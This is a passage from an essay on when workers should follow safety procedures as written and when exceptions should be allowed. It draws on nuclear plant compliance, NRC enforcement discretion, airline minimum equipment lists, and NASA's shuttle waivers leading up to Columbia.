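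The squadron had developed its own routine for 22 of the 33 situations. Some were legal. For example, the official process for getting land for an exercise took at least two weeks and a lot of paperwork, so staff put everything the authorities needed on a single page. But 12 of the 22 routines broke a rule, in one case a flight rule, and the squadron hid seven of those 12 from the rest of the air force.

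The researchers rated four of the 22 routines as making the work slightly riskier and four as making it safer. Three of the four riskier routines broke rules. The researchers also found that the squadron had tested only one routine for new risks and shared only one with other units, and that the air force had written none of them into its rules. As a result, risky routines stayed in use and good ones did not spread.

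The researchers conclude that organisations do better if they combine the two models. They recommend that people who depart from a rule explain why to their colleagues and supervisors, and that everyone reviews the decision after the task. The finding about secrecy supports this. The finding that the routines helped the squadron meet its goals is much weaker, because the researchers defined such a routine as a solution that improved matters, so a failed improvisation was unlikely to make their list. They had also picked this squadron because they thought it was good at improvising. Dekker made the same complaint about accident studies, which choose their cases by their outcomes.

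### How often chemical workers say they depart from procedures

At a large international chemical company, Mendoza and colleagues asked 26 people who used procedures every day how often they departed from them, either by not using the procedure or by not following it exactly. The average answer was 30.8 per cent of the time. Thirteen administrators, who managed or reviewed procedures and safety, guessed 19.8 per cent. Three administrators who based their estimates on internal error reports put it at 5 per cent on average.

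The difference between 30.8 and 19.8 is only a rough measure of the gap between imagined and actual work. All the workers were at one site in the southern United States, while the administrators worked at several. The sample is small, individual answers ranged from never to 90 per cent of the time, and both groups were guessing. The figure from the error reports is more informative, because it shows how little of the gap managers learn about through official reporting. Workers gave reasons for departing from procedures on purpose, and error reports are not designed to record those reasons.

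The workers' reasons for departing from procedures bear on the first premise of the four-premise argument, that people cannot follow some rules. Only five of the 26 workers gave organisational reasons, such as errors in a procedure that forced them to depart from it, while twelve said they departed more often on jobs they did frequently. One, who loaded railcars, described doing all the checks at the bottom of the car before climbing up, instead of going back and forth in the procedure's order. Fourteen said they followed the text more closely on unfamiliar jobs, and five said they did so on dangerous ones.

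Most of these procedures seem to have been workable but slower than they needed to be. That still supports asking workers to help edit them, as Mendoza and colleagues recommend, but it gives less support to the idea that people break rules because they have no choice. The workers also sound more careful than the enforcement view implies. However, familiarity is a poor guide to danger, since vibration and O-ring erosion both did damage in familiar work.

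Mendoza and colleagues use Hollnagel's vocabulary but do not share all his conclusions. They want to know what workers who never depart from procedures have in common, so that other workers can learn to follow procedures as consistently.

### Safety clutter and the trial that removed rules

In his later work, including *Safety Differently* (2014) and *The Safety Anarchist* (2018), Dekker turned his attention from procedures that fit the work badly to the amount of safety paperwork. "We have the paperwork to show we are safe", he says, "and then we blow stuff up!" He thinks organisations have come to treat workers as a problem to control and safety as something to prove to people higher up.

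Some of his colleagues at Griffith call the excess "safety clutter", meaning activities done in the name of safety that do not make the work safer. It includes forms that collect the same information twice and site-wide rules that make no sense for a particular job. The road company's hard hats on the live motorway would be an example. Clutter builds up because adding a check after an accident looks responsible, and a manager who removes one will be blamed if anything happens later.

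But it is hard to tell which rules are clutter. Provan and Rae's (2019) textbook chapter for Australian safety professionals covers how to avoid clutter, but it also lists several uses for rules besides guiding the person who follows them, such as coordinating people and storing what the organisation has learned. A form that looks pointless to the person filling it in may be how another team finds out what that person is doing. The Black Hawk pilots could fly without being listed in the air tasking order, but people in other aircraft needed them to be listed.

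Researchers from Griffith University's safety laboratory worked with the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths to test what happens "when you take the rules away" and whether there is a better way to manage safety (Griffith University, 2017). They reasoned that if workers do not set out to hurt themselves and managers are competent, a company might be able to do away with the bureaucracy and let people do their jobs. Before the main trial, they selected and surveyed seven stores in South East Queensland for a pilot phase.

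Dekker has presented the trial as a success, but even a well-run trial of this size could miss a substantial increase in injuries. Suppose each store normally has ten injuries a year, and researchers compare seven stores without the rules with seven that keep them for a year. If removing the rules raised injuries by 20 per cent, they would expect 84 injuries in the stores without the rules and 70 in the others. Chance alone often produces differences that large, so the comparison would reach the usual standard of statistical significance only about one time in five.

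A supermarket also differs from a refinery in the accidents it has to prevent. Injuries in a shop are mostly minor and fairly frequent, so staff learn from them and a bad change eventually shows up in the injury figures. Explosions at refineries are so rare that a plant could remove a vital check and go years without one.

In *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022), the psychologist Dominic Cooper argues more broadly that supporters of Safety-II have published very little evidence that it reduces accidents. Cooper is hardly neutral, since he has spent much of his career on behaviour-based safety, which relies on observing and correcting how people work and which Dekker criticises. But the studies discussed here mostly support his claim, because none of them measured accidents before and after a company adopted the approach. The Dutch researchers interviewed people, Ashraf and colleagues used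 a simulator, and Mendoza and colleagues collected estimates.

Dekker would answer that counting injuries is a bad way to measure safety, and he has proposed an index of an organisation's capacities instead. He has a point about rare disasters, which injury counts do not predict. But his supporters would still need to show that organisations with more of these capacities have fewer disasters. Otherwise, nobody could tell if the approach had failed.

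*Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety*, a 2024 essay collection by Le Coze and Journé, also sets a historical case for rules beside the case for judgement. In the opening essay, Le Coze points out that countries that tightened and enforced their safety laws became safer, and that businesses under market pressure tend to neglect safety unless someone makes them attend to it. The Titanic carried 20 lifeboats, half of what it needed, and the disaster changed the rule for later ships. This evidence is very broad, and richer countries became safer for other reasons too. Still, it suggests that the road company's vibration limit was worth having even while the gangs ignored it.

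Le Coze's other transport example fits Dekker better. In 1842, a train crashed and caught fire at Meudon, near Paris, killing 55 passengers. Many died because the railway locked the carriage doors after departure. Following that rule properly had trapped them, so the railway abolished it.

### Whether the gap excuses the breach

Managers often worry that this argument gives workers permission to ignore rules they dislike. If every procedure is incomplete and skilled people adapt, anyone caught taking a shortcut can call it adaptation. The chemical plant workers who thought they had a better way to do a job may have been right, but the worker who opened the vent valve quickly may have thought the same, as far as anyone can tell from the video.

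Companies usually apply these ideas under the name of human and organisational performance. A short guide from Norsk Industri, the Norwegian industry federation, accepts that there is always a gap between the rules and the work, but says this doesn't excuse anyone from following the rules. It says managers should treat the gap as information, and ask workers what makes the job difficult and whether they can follow the rules at all. The guide replaces the old message, that people who broke the rules would be punished, with "follow the rules, and if you can’t, then speak up".

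That position is sensible because it keeps the rule in force while the organisation finds out what is wrong with it, so a worker cannot change a rule by ignoring it. But it works only if the organisation responds to what workers report. The Dutch squadron kept seven rule-breaking routines to itself, and the researchers attributed this to an organisation that treated departures from the rules as violations to stamp out. A nurse who reports every week that she cannot find the keys to the medicine cupboard, and hears nothing back, will keep carrying ampoules in her pocket and will probably stop reporting the problem.

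The guide also leaves out what the worker should do in the meantime. Someone who has spoken up at two in the morning still has a half-finished job and a rule that does not fit it. He can ask for a waiver, if anyone with the authority to grant one is available. He can carry on and explain himself afterwards, as the Dutch researchers would allow. Or he can stop work until someone changes the procedure, as nuclear power plants tell their operators to do.

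## The case for following the rule as written: nuclear power

American nuclear power plants ask their workers for verbatim compliance, which means carrying out each step as written, in order, and stopping if they cannot do one. Workers who stop have to get the procedure changed before they continue, even when they are sure they know a better way. Hollnagel would call this unrealistic, but the nuclear industry has reasons for asking for it, and there is some evidence that people can do it.

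### Why a worker should not judge each step

The main reason to follow a procedure as written is that the plant's designers know about hazards the worker cannot see from where he stands. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so some cooling equipment must stay available even while crews carry out hundreds of repairs. Bourrier (1996), in *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants*, explains that maintenance crews working on equipment must therefore follow the operators' instructions about what has to stay available. A mechanic who finds it quicker to close a different valve could cut off a pump that the operators are counting on as a backup, and he would see no sign of it where he was working. A foreman at one of the plants told Bourrier that a technician "may not have the whole picture".

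Another reason is that someone who habitually skips the steps he thinks pointless has to judge every step, and he will sometimes be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a procedure has 20 pointless steps and 180 that matter, and that a worker judges each step correctly 95 per cent of the time. He will skip 19 of the pointless steps, but also nine that matter, so nearly a third of his omissions are dangerous. He will probably not find out, because most of the dangerous omissions do no harm on any given day.

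Supporters of verbatim compliance add that the habit of breaking rules spreads from trivial rules to vital ones. The evidence for this is weak, because Iszatt-White's findings on the road gangs concern only attitudes, and some of the chemical workers said they followed procedures more closely on dangerous jobs. But those workers were relying on their own judgment of which jobs were dangerous, and supporters argue that this judgment is unreliable.

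Verbatim compliance also guards against the mismatched local habits that Snook blamed for the Black Hawk shootdown, because each unit can safely assume that the others are following the procedures as written. In the collection he edited with Journé, Le Coze finds it hard to imagine nuclear plants or airlines becoming as safe as they are now without rules and people who comply with them, though he thinks rules are only part of the explanation.

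### How a plant puts it into practice

*Maintenance Dept. Procedures & Policies* (Larson, 2011), a training text for maintenance staff at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, quotes the plant's rule: "Perform all procedures exactly as written." Before anyone works from a copy of a procedure, someone must mark it "issued for use" with a name, a date and an expiry date no more than 31 days away. Workers must check that the copy is still valid before they start work on their shift.

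Nuclear plant workers keep their place in a written procedure by circling each step's number when they begin it and drawing a slash through the circle when they finish, before moving to the next step. If a phone call or shift change interrupts the work, anyone can see where it stopped. Workers mark cautions and notes the same way, which makes warnings harder to skip.

The plant sets a minimum for how closely workers must consult each procedure, based on the consequences of a mistake. A supervisor can require closer consultation if, for example, the worker is inexperienced.

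| Level of use | Kind of job | How the worker uses the procedure | When he signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | He could not undo a mistake, for example on running equipment that could shut down the reactor | In hand wherever practical; he reads each step and does it at once | After each step |
| Periodic | He could catch and correct a mistake, for example while overhauling a machine that is out of service | Usually at the job site; he reads a group of steps before, during or after doing them | By the end of the shift |
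| Reference | Simple and frequent, such as bolting or lubrication | From memory, after reviewing it as often as he needs to | By the end of the shift |

Some procedures combine levels, with the strictest applying only to the critical parts. The level determines how often the worker looks at the page, but at every level he must either follow the procedure as written or stop and ask for a change. At Diablo Canyon, the railcar loader who does his checks in his own order would be breaking the rule, although he could ask for that order to become the official one.

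Larson says workers must stop when they find a technical fault in the procedure, an added risk to people or equipment, a step they cannot perform, an unexpected result, or a procedure that does not suit the task. They must then put the equipment in a safe condition and talk to the supervisor. The plant has three rapid ways to change a procedure besides its normal revision process. Larson also tells workers to use their knowledge and a questioning attitude. Workers use their judgement to notice that a procedure is wrong, and someone else decides what to do instead.

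### Three Mile Island and the change to symptoms

Maintenance crews can usually stop and wait, but a control-room crew in an accident may not be able to. Their procedures also used to depend heavily on the crew working out what had gone wrong. On 28 March 1979, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost the flow of water to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened as designed to let off pressure, but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took this to mean the valve was shut. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

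The plant had a procedure for losing cooling water, but the operators had to recognise the leak before they could use the procedure. In the leaks they knew about, the reactor's pressure fell and so did the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates that pressure. This time the level rose. The operators had learned never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water, and about half of the core melted. President Carter's commission on the accident judged that the procedures were confusing enough to lead operators to take the wrong actions.

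Engineers call such procedures event-based because each covers one kind of accident, so the crew must identify the accident before choosing a procedure. This is much harder when faults combine. Ten possible faults can form 45 pairs, and nobody is likely to write and rehearse a procedure for every pair.

After the accident the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, required plants to rewrite their emergency procedures around symptoms. In plants that use the Westinghouse company's version, it works roughly like this:

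1. When the reactor shuts down automatically, the crew open the same first procedure, whatever the cause.
2. They check a fixed series of readings, such as the pressure in each steam generator, and abnormal readings direct them to a particular recovery procedure.
3. Meanwhile one of them keeps checking six safety functions in order of urgency, including whether the chain reaction has stopped, whether water is cooling the core and whether the heat has somewhere to go.
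4. If one of these functions is failing, the crew leave what they are doing and restore it, even if they do not yet know why it failed.

A list of six functions stays the same length when faults combine. The crew still diagnose the fault, but the procedure writers have done most of the reasoning beforehand, and the crew can protect the core before they finish the diagnosis. At Three Mile Island, the rising water level would probably still have puzzled a crew with such procedures. But they would have had an instruction to keep the emergency pumps running while the water in the reactor was too close to boiling, and the instruments showed that it was.

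The best argument for written rules in an emergency is that the people who write them have more time and better information than the operators. At Three Mile Island, the operators had minutes and misleading instruments, while the people who wrote the new procedures had months and could run computer analyses. But this is an odd argument for obedience, because the operators were partly following what they had learned. The industry improved matters by writing better procedures, and insisting that crews follow them made sense only after that.

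### What crews did in the simulator

Once the procedures covered so much, some people in the industry concluded that a crew only needed to read them and carry out the steps. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, tested that view for the NRC. They filmed crews of four or five people during regular retraining in the simulators of two plants. Up to 11 crews took part at each plant, including all those then on shift.

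Each crew faced two emergencies. In one, reactor coolant leaked into a connected system. In the other, the plant lost the water supply that removes heat through the steam generators while the pressuriser's relief valve was leaking. The same kind of valve had stuck open at Three Mile Island. Each plant ran its own variants, giving four scenarios and 38 cases to analyse.

All four scenarios contained situations that the procedures did not fully cover. In one version of the coolant leak, the plant had a procedure for that accident, but crews following the steps could not always reach it. That procedure also did not cover a further leak into another cooling system. Most crews searched for the leaks on their own, using diagrams and alarm printouts, while still working through the emergency procedures. Some noticed that they were going in a loop through the procedures and found another way through.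 The procedures for the lost water supply did not help crews find the leaking relief valve, but most found it.

One scenario shows why literal compliance can be dangerous. Crews at one plant restored the water supply and then, as instructed, returned to the procedure they had been using before they lost it. Some of its steps would have made them lose the supply again. The engineers who developed the procedures knew this and had noted in a background document that operators would need to use their judgement. Most crews correctly skipped those steps.

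The crews' judgement was not always good. Two crews decided not to start a safety system because they thought the readings came from normal cooling, when there was a leak. At the other plant, a note in the procedure left the crew free to start the same system if conditions got worse. Most crews did not realise they had this choice, and let conditions worsen until a reading reached the point at which the procedure had a clear instruction. The crews experienced both sides of Dekker's double bind, and giving people discretion did little for those used to waiting for an instruction.

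In each scenario at least one crew, or about 10 per cent, had difficulty finding the source of the trouble and dealing with it. That percentage is very rough because each scenario had only nine or ten crews. With so few, a single failure could reflect a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 40 per cent. Roth and colleagues also chose difficult emergencies on purpose, so the results cannot show how often real emergencies go beyond what the procedures cover. The study had no comparison group of crews without the procedures or crews ordered to follow them literally.

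Even so, a few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that a crew only needs to follow the steps. These cases do not support letting crews improvise freely, since the successful crews used the procedures throughout and checked whether the procedures were working. Roth and colleagues concluded that the procedures had greatly reduced, but not eliminated, the need for crews to work out a diagnosis and a response on the spot. Some reliability analysts have since gone further and count a crew as failing when it does not do what the plant needs, whether or not it follows the procedure.

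### The emergency departure clause

American law also allows for emergencies that the rules did not foresee. A reactor's licence comes with technical specifications, which set operating limits and the actions operators must take outside them. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a federal regulation, a plant may depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications in an emergency without asking the NRC first. The NRC's newer rules for advanced reactors, available in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), contain almost the same wording.

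A plant may depart from a license condition or technical specification only if the action is reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. A companion paragraph, 50.54(y), covers who may approve the departure. According to the NRC's notice to plants, *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, the lowest-ranking person who may do so is a licensed senior operator, who normally supervises the control room. The rules for advanced reactors also let a "generally licensed" reactor operator approve it in some plants.

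The clause works as a waiver the regulator has granted in advance. It specifies who may use it, and one of those people is on site at all hours. The plant has to report any departure to the NRC within an hour, so departures stay visible. The clause does not cover shortcuts taken to save time, and a plant that wants relief outside an emergency has to ask the NRC for an exemption or enforcement discretion.

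The clause gives operators legal cover, so fear of breaking the licence should not stop them from protecting the public. But it cannot help a crew that does not notice that the rules no longer fit. The example of the simulator crews who overlooked their discretion suggests that this can happen in practice. Operators would need to practise recognising such situations, much as Dekker wants pilots to practise dropping tasks.

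### Whether fast correction keeps people compliant

Emergencies are rare, and most of a plant's procedures are for routine work such as repairs, where Rasmussen and Hollnagel would expect practice to depart from the written steps. Bourrier, a French sociologist, began by expecting the same. The school of sociology she used holds that people never strictly obey formal rules and constantly turn them to their own advantage. In 1992 and 1993 she studied maintenance at two American plants, which she calls A1 and A2, during planned shutdowns, when crews refuel the reactor and do repairs they cannot do while it is running.

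Workers at both plants complied with the procedures. Both plants accepted that the procedures contained mistakes and had set up a quick way to correct them on site. At A1, neither workers nor foremen could change a procedure, but section engineers could, and the plant had as many of them as foremen. During a shutdown the engineers worked in the foremen's offices, so a foreman with a problem usually got an answer quickly.

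A2 let the foremen and their crews write the changes themselves. A committee of senior managers first had to approve any change that concerned equipment important for safety. The committee met every morning and could meet at any other time if necessary. Bourrier noticed that the managers paid less attention to technical details than to how the foreman and crew had decided that they needed the change.

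At the first French plant Bourrier had studied, managers tacitly left gaps in the procedures for skilled workers to fill. Workers had to fill these gaps if they wanted to keep some independence and look competent to their colleagues. Bourrier also reports that workers there worked around the system when they expected that waiting for approval of a change would put their schedule at risk. A2's managers had set up their committee partly to avoid this.

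This is weaker evidence than it looks for the idea that people follow rules strictly if they can get bad ones changed quickly. Bourrier saw each American plant over a limited period, and she did not count departures from procedure or go back to see whether compliance lasted. Larson's text shows that an American plant was still teaching verbatim compliance in 2011, with rapid ways to change a procedure, but a training text describes how work is supposed to be done, which may differ from how it is done. Bourrier's work therefore shows only that strict compliance and quick correction existed together at two plants in the early 1990s.

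It is also hard to say how much of the compliance came from correcting procedures quickly. The two plants had plenty of money for support. A1 employed almost 100 people in a centre that planned maintenance all year round, and spent 18 months preparing for each shutdown. Both plants also enforced the rules. A mechanic at A2 told Bourrier, "if you fail to follow it you're in big trouble", and said this was why he and his colleagues so often had to change the procedure. The threat made it risky to ignore a faulty step, and being able to change the procedure quickly gave him another way to finish the job. The Dutch squadron that hid its rule-breaking routines faced a similar threat but had no easy way to get the rules changed.

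The French plant raises a different objection, since Bourrier describes it as having an impressive safety record and high productivity. If so, verbatim compliance is not the only way to run a safe nuclear plant. But one plant's record without a serious accident proves little, for the same reason that 200 uses of a shortcut prove little. *The Contribution of Organizational Design to Safety* (Bourrier, 2005) argues that researchers have learned a lot from how workers reinterpret rules but have largely neglected how the design of the organisation affects safety. Bourrier's American plants are a good example, because they differed from the French plant less in workers' attitude to rules than in what the organisation did when someone found a bad rule.

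### Good procedures and independent inspection

Correcting procedures quickly is not enough if most of them are bad. Suppose that 100 of the steps in the 200-step procedure are pointless. A worker who judges 95 per cent of steps correctly will now skip 95 pointless steps and five that matter, so only one omission in 20 is dangerous, compared with nearly one in three before. He will also gain much more by skipping, and if he stopped to report every pointless step he would never finish. The case for telling workers not to judge which steps matter is therefore strongest where the rule-writers have already removed most of the pointless ones. This is awkward for organisations that demand verbatim compliance first and promise to improve the procedures later.

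The plant also has to check whether workers follow the procedures. Circles, slashes and signatures leave a record, but a worker can fill them in without doing the steps, just as an aircraft mechanic can sign for a repair that he had to improvise. The two American plants used quality-control inspectors to check jobs in the field. At A1, these were usually outside contractors certified in the relevant trade. The inspectors also helped crews struggling with a step, and the workers mostly accepted them as colleagues.

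A2 used its own craftsmen as inspectors. Each week a foreman asked a technician to volunteer, and for that week the technician reported to the head of quality control instead of the foreman. Workers told Bourrier that these inspectors knew the plant so well that "no bad work could be hidden from them". She accepts this, but the claim comes from the people whom the system trusted, and inspectors seem likely to go easy on their friends. She gives no figures for how many faults either kind of inspector found.

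Both plants answered to the NRC as well as to their own inspectors. The NRC sets requirements for how plants control the quality of their work, keeps its own inspectors at every operating plant, and can fine a plant or order it to shut down. Plant managers can change a maintenance step within hours, but they need the NRC's agreement to change the conditions of their licence.

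## The case for authorised exceptions: waivers and formal deviations

A plant may need to depart from a licence condition before the licence can be changed. Suppose a backup pump breaks on a Friday and the licence gives the plant three days to mend it. By Sunday the managers may know that the spare part will not arrive until Tuesday. Rewriting the licence because of one late delivery would be excessive, but running past the deadline without permission would be a violation. People who take a middle position between enforcing rules and revising them would keep the rule but allow a departure that is requested, justified, limited and recorded.

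Under a waiver process, the rule still binds everyone who has not asked for an exception, which should please those who favour enforcement. The rule's author also learns from each request where the rule fits badly. But NASA had a waiver process too, and one manager used it to lift the same launch constraint before each of the six flights before Challenger's last.

### What a sound waiver contains

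1. The applicant names the exact rule, so that nobody can stretch the permission to cover another one.
2. Someone analyses the hazard that the rule guards against, and finds out what caused the problem.
3. The applicant adds compensating measures, such as an extra inspection, to replace some of the lost protection.
4. The person who approves the waiver does not own the schedule, because a manager who will have to answer for a late job has a reason to say yes.
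5. The waiver expires on a set date, after which the rule applies again unless someone makes a new case.
6. It goes into a log that the public, or at least an auditor, can read.
7. Repeated waivers of one rule send it back to its author, since a rule that needs constant exceptions may be unworkable.

### One item on a minimum equipment list

Airlines use permissions of this kind every day, and most decisions about what to allow are made in advance. American rules forbid an airliner to take off with broken equipment unless the airline has a minimum equipment list for that type of aircraft. The manufacturer proposes which items can safely be out of service for a while. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews the proposal and issues a master list. Each airline then writes its own list, which can be stricter than the master list but not looser, and the FAA must approve it. The airline's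 list cannot include equipment that is essential in all conditions.

Suppose a captain finds on landing that one of the aircraft's two thrust reversers, which turn engine thrust forwards to help slow the aircraft on the runway, did not open. She writes the defect in the logbook. A mechanic who cannot fix it before the next departure looks it up in the list. A typical entry allows the aircraft to fly with one reverser out of service if mechanics lock it shut so that it cannot open in flight and the pilots calculate their runway distances without relying on it. The mechanic locks the reverser, puts a notice beside its lever and records in the logbook, for the next crew, that the repair has been deferred.

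Items like this usually fall in category C, which gives the airline ten days to make the repair, not counting the day of the defect, so the repair is due by the end of 13 March. Other categories allow three days, 120 days or a period specific to the item. The FAA normally lets an airline extend a ten-day deadline, but the airline must tell the agency within 24 hours of doing so. If the deadline passes without a repair or an extension, the aircraft may not fly. Even before the deadline, any captain can refuse to take the aircraft, for example if the destination has a short, icy runway.

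The FAA has already set the conditions for the exception, so the mechanic who approves it has little room to make concessions, even though the mechanic's employer wants its aircraft to leave on time.

A waiver that lets an aircraft fly with a broken item may not deal with whatever broke it. In August 2008 the crew of a Spanair airliner at Madrid returned to the stand because a probe heater that should have come on only in flight was running on the ground. A mechanic disconnected the heater, as the minimum equipment list allowed when the crew expected no icing. The pilots then tried to take off without setting the flaps and slats. The alarm that should have warned them did not sound, and 154 people died. The heater and the alarm both depended on a relay that told several systems whether the aircraft was on the ground. Spanish investigators could not establish for certain why the alarm failed,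 but a fault in that relay would explain both problems.

### When a pilot cannot ask

In an emergency that needs immediate action, such as smoke in the cockpit, a captain has no time to check whether an exception is allowed. American flight rules therefore let the pilot in command depart from any of the general operating rules, but only as far as the emergency requires. This resembles the clause for nuclear plants, except that the pilot needs nobody else's approval.

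The reporting duty makes up for some of that. A private pilot must send the FAA a written account if the agency asks for one, while an airline captain must send one within ten days of returning to base, whether or not the agency asks. So the rule-writer still learns which rule the pilot deviated from and why, and someone outside the cockpit can judge whether the deviation was necessary. The FAA can also penalise a pilot whose own carelessness caused the emergency.

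Pilots have good reason not to abuse their authority to deviate from rules, because they are on the aircraft. A manager who approves a waiver from an office does not share the risk, which is one reason to require more analysis and independent approval.

### Nuclear exemptions and enforcement discretion

The operator of a nuclear plant can ask the NRC for a lasting exemption from a regulation. It must show that the exemption would not create undue risk and that special circumstances apply. For example, applying the rule might not serve its purpose at that plant. Compliance costs also qualify, but only if they would be far higher than the NRC expected when it adopted the rule, or far higher than at similar plants.

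The broken pump needs a quicker process. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), an appendix to its enforcement manual, explains how its staff may agree not to enforce a licence condition for a few days, since obeying the licence is sometimes the riskier choice. The NRC regards running at power and being fully shut down as a reactor's two safest states, and moving between them can add risk. Shutting down on Monday to satisfy the licence and starting up again on Wednesday might therefore be more dangerous than running until Tuesday without one backup pump.

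Plants have to estimate the added risk by taking the yearly probability of core damage with the equipment out of service, subtracting the normal probability, and multiplying the difference by the length of the exception. Under the guideline, the result should not exceed 5 in 10 million. Suppose the normal figure is 1 in 100,000 a year and losing the pump raises it to 4 in 100,000. Over five days the added probability is 3 in 100,000 times 5/365, or about 4.1 in 10 million, which is within the guideline. It reaches the guideline after about six days. The NRC does not treat the figure as pass or fail, and its analysts make a separate estimate.

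The plant must also show that it understands the cause, including whether the same fault could affect other equipment. It must explain how each compensating measure lowers the risk, and its request must specify the licence condition and when the deadline expires. A regional head of the NRC decides with the agreement of headquarters, and inspectors based at the plant check the managers' claims as far as they can. If the NRC has not decided by the deadline, the plant must obey the licence.

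The rules on expiry are strict but slightly inconsistent. A plant that wants more than five days has to explain why it could not get an emergency licence amendment in that time, but the criteria in the same document set the limit at 72 hours. The NRC can end the permission early.

Further rules stop plants from using these notices routinely. Permission covers only the few days in question, so the NRC can still penalise any earlier violation that led to the problem. A plant cannot use a notice for planned maintenance, or after the NRC has rejected a permanent change on the same issue. It must list previous occasions, and the NRC may treat a recurrence as a sign that the plant never fixed the problem. After each case, the plant should consider whether the licence itself needs changing, for instance because two of its conditions conflict.

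The NRC estimates that a request takes a plant 150 hours on average, which is reasonable for a reactor but far too long for a nurse who cannot find the keys to the medicine cupboard.

### How NASA's waivers piled up

NASA also had a formal process for shuttle parts that did not meet a requirement and could not be redesigned or replaced. Engineers analysed the danger and wrote a case for flying anyway, and managers could then waive the requirement. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the shuttle's list of critical items had 5,396 entries. For 4,222 of them, failure could destroy the orbiter and kill the crew, and 3,233 of those, or 77 per cent, had waivers. More than 36 per cent of these waivers had gone ten years without a review.

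Many waivers were harmless paperwork. In *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, Kelly (2005) reported that a two-year review after the accident had cut the total, which included waivers for less critical parts, from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Reviewers found waivers for parts that no longer flew and for equipment that NASA had since redesigned, and one type of problem could account for hundreds of entries. The size of the cut is therefore a poor measure of how much safer the shuttle became. It does show that the waivers had no working expiry date, which would have removed the obsolete ones years earlier. The obsolete waivers also made it harder for managers to find the ones that mattered.

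In 1988, after Challenger, a committee examining NASA's risk management found that waiver decisions were subjective and had few consistent criteria. The engineers' written cases seemed biased towards showing that a design was safe. Managers who granted waivers were also responsible for cost and schedule, and the safety offices that might have objected got much of their money from the programmes they oversaw. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick quoted Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Columbia board, as saying that "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

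The Board recommended giving an independent engineering authority control of all technical requirements and waivers. One of its models was SUBSAFE, which the US Navy created in 1963, two months after losing the submarine Thresher. SUBSAFE grants few waivers, and a programme manager who wants to relax a requirement needs approval from both the body that owns it and the body that verifies compliance. The Board also noted that launches with independent checks by the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit engineering body, failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. That comparison is weak evidence, because the two groups may have flown different rockets and the checks covered much more than waivers. The argument about motives is stronger, and it applies equally to clauses in AI safety frameworks that let a company excuse itself.

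| Part of a waiver | Minimum equipment list | Emergency authority in flight | Nuclear enforcement discretion | Shuttle waivers before 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule named | Entry for the broken item | Pilot explains afterwards | Licence condition and its deadline | Requirement the part did not meet |
| Hazard analysis | Manufacturer and FAA, in advance | Pilot's judgement at the time | Plant and NRC, separately | Engineers' case for keeping the part |
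| Compensating measures | Set out in the entry | Whatever the pilot can manage | Plant ties each one to a risk | Tests and inspections in the engineers' case |
| Approver | FAA for the list, airline for each use | Pilot alone | NRC | Managers responsible for schedule |
| Expiry | Often 3, 10 or 120 days | End of the emergency | Normally within five days | None that worked |
| Log | Aircraft logbook | Report to the FAA | Letters on the NRC's website | Database that only experts could use well |
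| Repeats | Airline monitors its own defects | FAA can study the reports | Count against the plant | Rarely led to a fix |

### Foam as an accepted risk

The foam that destroyed Columbia shows how weak exceptions can undermine a sound requirement. The shuttle's external fuel tank was insulated with foam, and the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. NASA's specification therefore prohibited debris from the tank's critical zone, except for material that heating would normally wear away. Columbia's first flight, in 1981, violated that requirement, and technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had images from 79 missions and found foam loss on 65 of them.

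The most dangerous pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand near the point where the tank joined the orbiter. After the first known loss, in 1983, managers declared the problem resolved because technicians had repaired the orbiter, although nobody had fixed the foam. In 1992 a piece about 26 inches by 10 came off and left the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office closed the case two days before the next flight by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", and the office in charge of the tank decided it was not a safety issue.

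NASA's definition allowed a risk to be accepted only if engineers knew and understood the threat and if its causes were unlikely to recur. Foam loss did not meet this definition. Engineers were still unsure why the foam came off, and the Board counted left-ramp losses on seven of the 72 missions with adequate images, or about one flight in ten. At that rate, the chance of at least one more loss in the next ten flights was about 64 per cent. NASA had missed two of the seven until after the accident, but even the losses its managers knew about had recurred.

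The last chance came in October 2002, when a foot-long piece of the ramp hit one of the shuttle's boosters. NASA's photographic analysts recommended listing it as an in-flight anomaly, which would have obliged managers to resolve the problem, or show that it was safe, before the next launch. Managers had listed every earlier ramp loss they knew of, but this time they told the tank office to find the cause and report by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to fly on 10 November. The deadline then slipped until after Columbia's planned return.

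Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and foam from the same ramp struck it. During the flight, the chair of the mission management team looked up the reasons for continuing to fly after October's foam loss and called them "lousy" in an email.

### Telling a waiver system from deviance in writing

The foam case had documents, reviews and a due date, so paperwork alone does not distinguish a sound system from Vaughan's normalization of deviance. A better sign is how approvers treat the previous exception. At the NRC, an earlier request for the same problem counts against the new one, whereas at NASA it tended to count in favour because managers regarded familiar problems as "in-family", meaning within their experience, and so less worrying.

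An auditor could look for this difference with four measurements. The first is the number of waivers open, which on average equals the number granted each year multiplied by their average duration in years. The NRC's public log, *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees*, lists five notices of enforcement discretion for 2024. If each lasted five days, the average number open at any time was 0.07, and even 100 a year would leave only one or two open. A shuttle part that NASA could not redesign needed a much longer waiver than a reactor pump, so the shuttle's total was bound to be higher, but it did not have to include waivers for parts that no longer flew.

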